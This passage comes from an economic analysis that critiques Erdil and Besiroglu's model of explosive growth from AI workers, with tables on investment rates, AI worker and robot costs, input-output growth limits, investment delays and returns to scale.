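|---|---|
| 20% | $15,000 |
| 30% | $27,000 |
| 40% | $41,000 |
| 75% | $100,000 |

Western countries have often invested about a fifth of their output, and some East Asian countries about two fifths. On Hear This Idea, Besiroglu said AI workers costing around $100,000 a year could still bring explosive growth if people invested enough. By this formula, that would require investing three quarters of output.

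At $15,000 each, a fifth of US output would buy about 270 million AI workers in one year, more than the whole US workforce. But trying to buy that many would raise the price. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, and they acknowledge that the model ignores the effect of demand on prices.

### What would an AI worker cost?

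Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate c at $15,000. They start from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 computer operations a second, and divide a year's worth of those operations by the number a dollar buys. But they count the operations a dollar buys over a chip's whole three-year life. The $15,000 is therefore roughly the cost of one year's work, whereas c in the model should be the price of adding a worker to the stock.

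Their chip figures imply a higher price. A $30,000 chip, running at 40% of its top speed, matches 1.6 brains. Adding the $30,000 they allow for three years of energy brings the cost to $37,500 per brain-equivalent. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output would grow at 16% a year, and it would have to invest 38% of its output to grow at 30%.

A larger correction in the opposite direction lowers the price per worker to about $8,600. People work about 2,000 hours a year, while a chip can run for all 8,760, so one brain-equivalent does the work of more than four people.

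More recent figures give a similar answer. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an analysis of how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own capital, prices an eight-chip server at $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. At top speed the server matches 30 brains, so the cost per worker is about $3,200, or $8,100 at 40% of top speed. The server's chips are no cheaper per operation than those in the paper by Erdil and Besiroglu, who expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years.

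AI also needs robot bodies for physical work, which Erdil and Besiroglu leave out. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes $30,000 for a mass-produced humanoid robot that works almost without a break. That adds about $7,000 per worker and brings the total for physical work to $10,000–15,000. Humanoid robots currently cost a few hundred thousand dollars each. At $100,000 per robot, the total would be $26,000–31,000, and 30% growth would require an investment rate of about 30%.

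The largest uncertainty is still how much computation the brain performs. Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, and Erdil and Besiroglu say that explosive growth would look unlikely at the prices they assume if the brain performed 10^16 operations a second instead of 10^15. It is also unknown whether AI that can replace workers will need as much computing as a brain, far more, or less.

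Wear and tear matters too, since chips last only a few years. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if AI workers and other capital lost 30% of their value each year, the economy would have to invest 40% of output rather than 20%.

### Factories may limit growth more than workers do

A more serious problem is that workers in this model end up with very little capital. The United States has about $390,000 of capital per worker. If AI workers cost $15,000 each, the model's economy keeps adding them until each has only $6,400 of other capital. Total output would then be five times the value of all buildings and machines, whereas today it is less than a third of their value. The Cobb-Douglas form allows this, but it is hard to see how a steel mill or a power station could produce so much more just by adding workers.

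*The AI Industrial Explosion* avoids this assumption. It uses US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and data on the buildings and machines each industry needs. It assumes that robots and computers replace people while everything else about production stays the same, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system can expand. Output shifts towards industries that make capital goods, so machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%.

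The annual growth rates below are converted from the continuous rates in the analysis. Each row adds an obstacle to those in the rows above.

| Assumption | Present operating hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 84% | 134% |
| Robots and computing have to be paid for | 75% | 120% |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 67% | 101% |
| Equipment takes a month to arrive and structures six months | 57% | 80% |
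| People consume about half of net output | 26% | 38% |

The cost of robots and computing has little effect on growth here, so even large errors in the price of an AI worker matter less than in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. If both cost ten times as much, the economy could still grow by 39% a year at present operating hours, but only if it reinvested everything, and before accounting for the later obstacles in the table. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reports that physical output would double about every year, but it also relies on US input-output tables, so it isn't independent confirmation.

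How much people reinvest matters far more. In the right-hand column, they would have to reinvest about 44% of net output (what is left after replacing worn-out capital) to reach 30% growth. If they reinvested a fifth, growth would be only about 12%, on the rough assumption that growth scales with the share reinvested. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that competition would push investment up, because a country that reinvested everything would soon out-produce one that consumed half. That is plausible for rival governments, but unlike the rest of the analysis, it is a guess about behaviour.

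The fossil fuel supply also limits how long the highest rates could last. According to the same analysis, building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. With plants running day and night, an economy powered by solar panels and batteries could grow by 57% a year, compared with 120% for one using fossil fuels at today's costs, before accounting for construction delays and consumption.

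The rates in the table also apply only after the economy has changed its mix of industries, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates would take several years. Growth would therefore rise gradually to its new level.

### Investment delays

Erdil and Besiroglu check whether slow investment would undermine their result. They let completed investment follow a moving average of what people have saved in the past. If growth would be g₀ without delays and the average delay is D years, the actual growth rate g satisfies

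g + D · g² = g₀

| Average delay | Growth if g₀ is 30% | g₀ needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | 39% |
| 2 years | 21% | 48% |
| 3 years | 19% | 57% |
| 5 years | 16% | 75% |

They conclude that delays matter little unless they are much longer than 18 months. That figure is mistaken because it assumes that a dollar of capital (AI workers included) produces two thirds of a dollar of output each year. By their own numbers, it produces about $1.50, so delays start to matter at around eight months. They also note that delays of a few years could cut growth to around 60% of its original rate, which they consider small compared with their other uncertainties. That is fair as a judgement about orders of magnitude, but after such a cut, an investment rate of 20% at their price of $15,000 would no longer be enough for 30% growth.

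Today's construction times suggest delays of this size at most. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that most factories take one to two years to build, and that Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in 168 days. The average delay is about half the construction time, because the last materials go in just before a factory opens. Even with an average delay of two years for structures and half a year for equipment, the analysis gives growth of 58% a year, down from 120%, if plants run day and night and people reinvest everything.

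Erdil and Besiroglu's model represents delays with a moving average, which lets part of each investment take effect at once, so delays slow growth without capping it. If each round of investment also needs a minimum amount of time, as Ord expects for AI research, an economy far above the threshold would eventually stop accelerating and grow at a steady rate, possibly well above 30%.

### Growth below the threshold

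With d at 0.6 and r at 0.32, output eventually grows roughly in proportion to the 12th power of time, so it becomes about 4,000 times as large whenever the time since the path began doubles. An economy growing at 40% a year on this path would still be growing at 30% a year ten years later, when its output would be about 31 times as large.

The next table compares economies that all start at 40% and follow their long-run paths for ten years.

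| d | Growth rate after 10 years | Rise in output over the 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 147% | 1,300-fold |
| 0.8 | 71% | 190-fold |
| 0.7 | 44% | 66-fold |
| 0.6 | 30% | 31-fold |
| 0.5 | 21% | 18-fold |

Growth would change gradually around the 0.68 threshold. An economy with returns to scale of 0.7 would look fairly similar to one at 0.6 for a decade, although only the first would be accelerating. An economy at 0.9 would grow much faster, and would run out of land and energy within the decade unless it became much more efficient at using them.

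Without new ideas, growth slows faster, but it slows quickly only if returns to scale are far below the measured values. If d is 0.6, for example, the growth rate halves each time inputs rise sixfold.

In all these cases output keeps growing forever, however slowly. Ord points out that this follows from the simple power laws in such models, in which diminishing returns never stop progress completely, so it is not evidence that technology could improve without limit.

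### Erdil and Besiroglu's probabilities

Erdil and Besiroglu call it "unlikely" (a 10–33% probability on their scale) that fixed inputs would block explosive growth, and "very unlikely" (1–10%) that research proving harder than expected would.

The calculations support the first judgement reasonably well, but the 0.68 threshold adds little to that support. A single year of 30% growth counts as explosive, so fixed inputs could block it only by holding growth down from the beginning. In the earlier example of land that is hard to replace (σ at 0.5), output could rise more than sixfold before d fell to 0.68, which takes seven years at 30% a year. A more likely obstacle is that people couldn't build mines and power stations fast enough. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, growth with plants running day and night drops to 18% a year if all mining, oil and gas extraction needs 20 times as much capital,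 even when people reinvest everything. That assumption is extreme, since the paper's estimate is that copper and similar metals will need only two or three times as much capital over the first few doublings of the economy.

Their starting point of 40% is much weaker evidence because it rests on a single past bottleneck. Davidson's figures suggest that growth accelerated roughly 100-fold, rather than 30-fold, before population became a limit. With that change, the same formula would give 33%, which also deserves little weight.

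The second judgement depends almost entirely on the AI-worker model. If that model is roughly right, poor research returns wouldn't prevent explosive growth, because growth could exceed 30% even if r were zero. The input-output calculation supports this, because it assumes no technological progress beyond automation. However, both results depend on high investment or cheap AI workers, and a figure as low as 1–10% makes sense only for someone fairly confident of one or the other. Poor research returns would still affect how long the fast growth lasted and how much richer it made people.

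Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge five of them "unlikely" and four "very unlikely" to block explosive growth. If "unlikely" meant a 20% chance and "very unlikely" meant 5%, and the objections were independent, the chance that none of them succeeded would be only 27%. But they argue that the objections are correlated, because very capable AI would help to overcome most bottlenecks at once. They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (33–66%) if AI can do nearly all human work. In its summary, Epoch AI puts the odds at "perhaps slightly better than even". Besiroglu later put them at about three in four on the podcast Hear This Idea.

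In the input-output calculation, growth can fall from 80% a year to 12% solely because people choose to consume most of the extra output. The nine objections do not include the possibility that people might do this.
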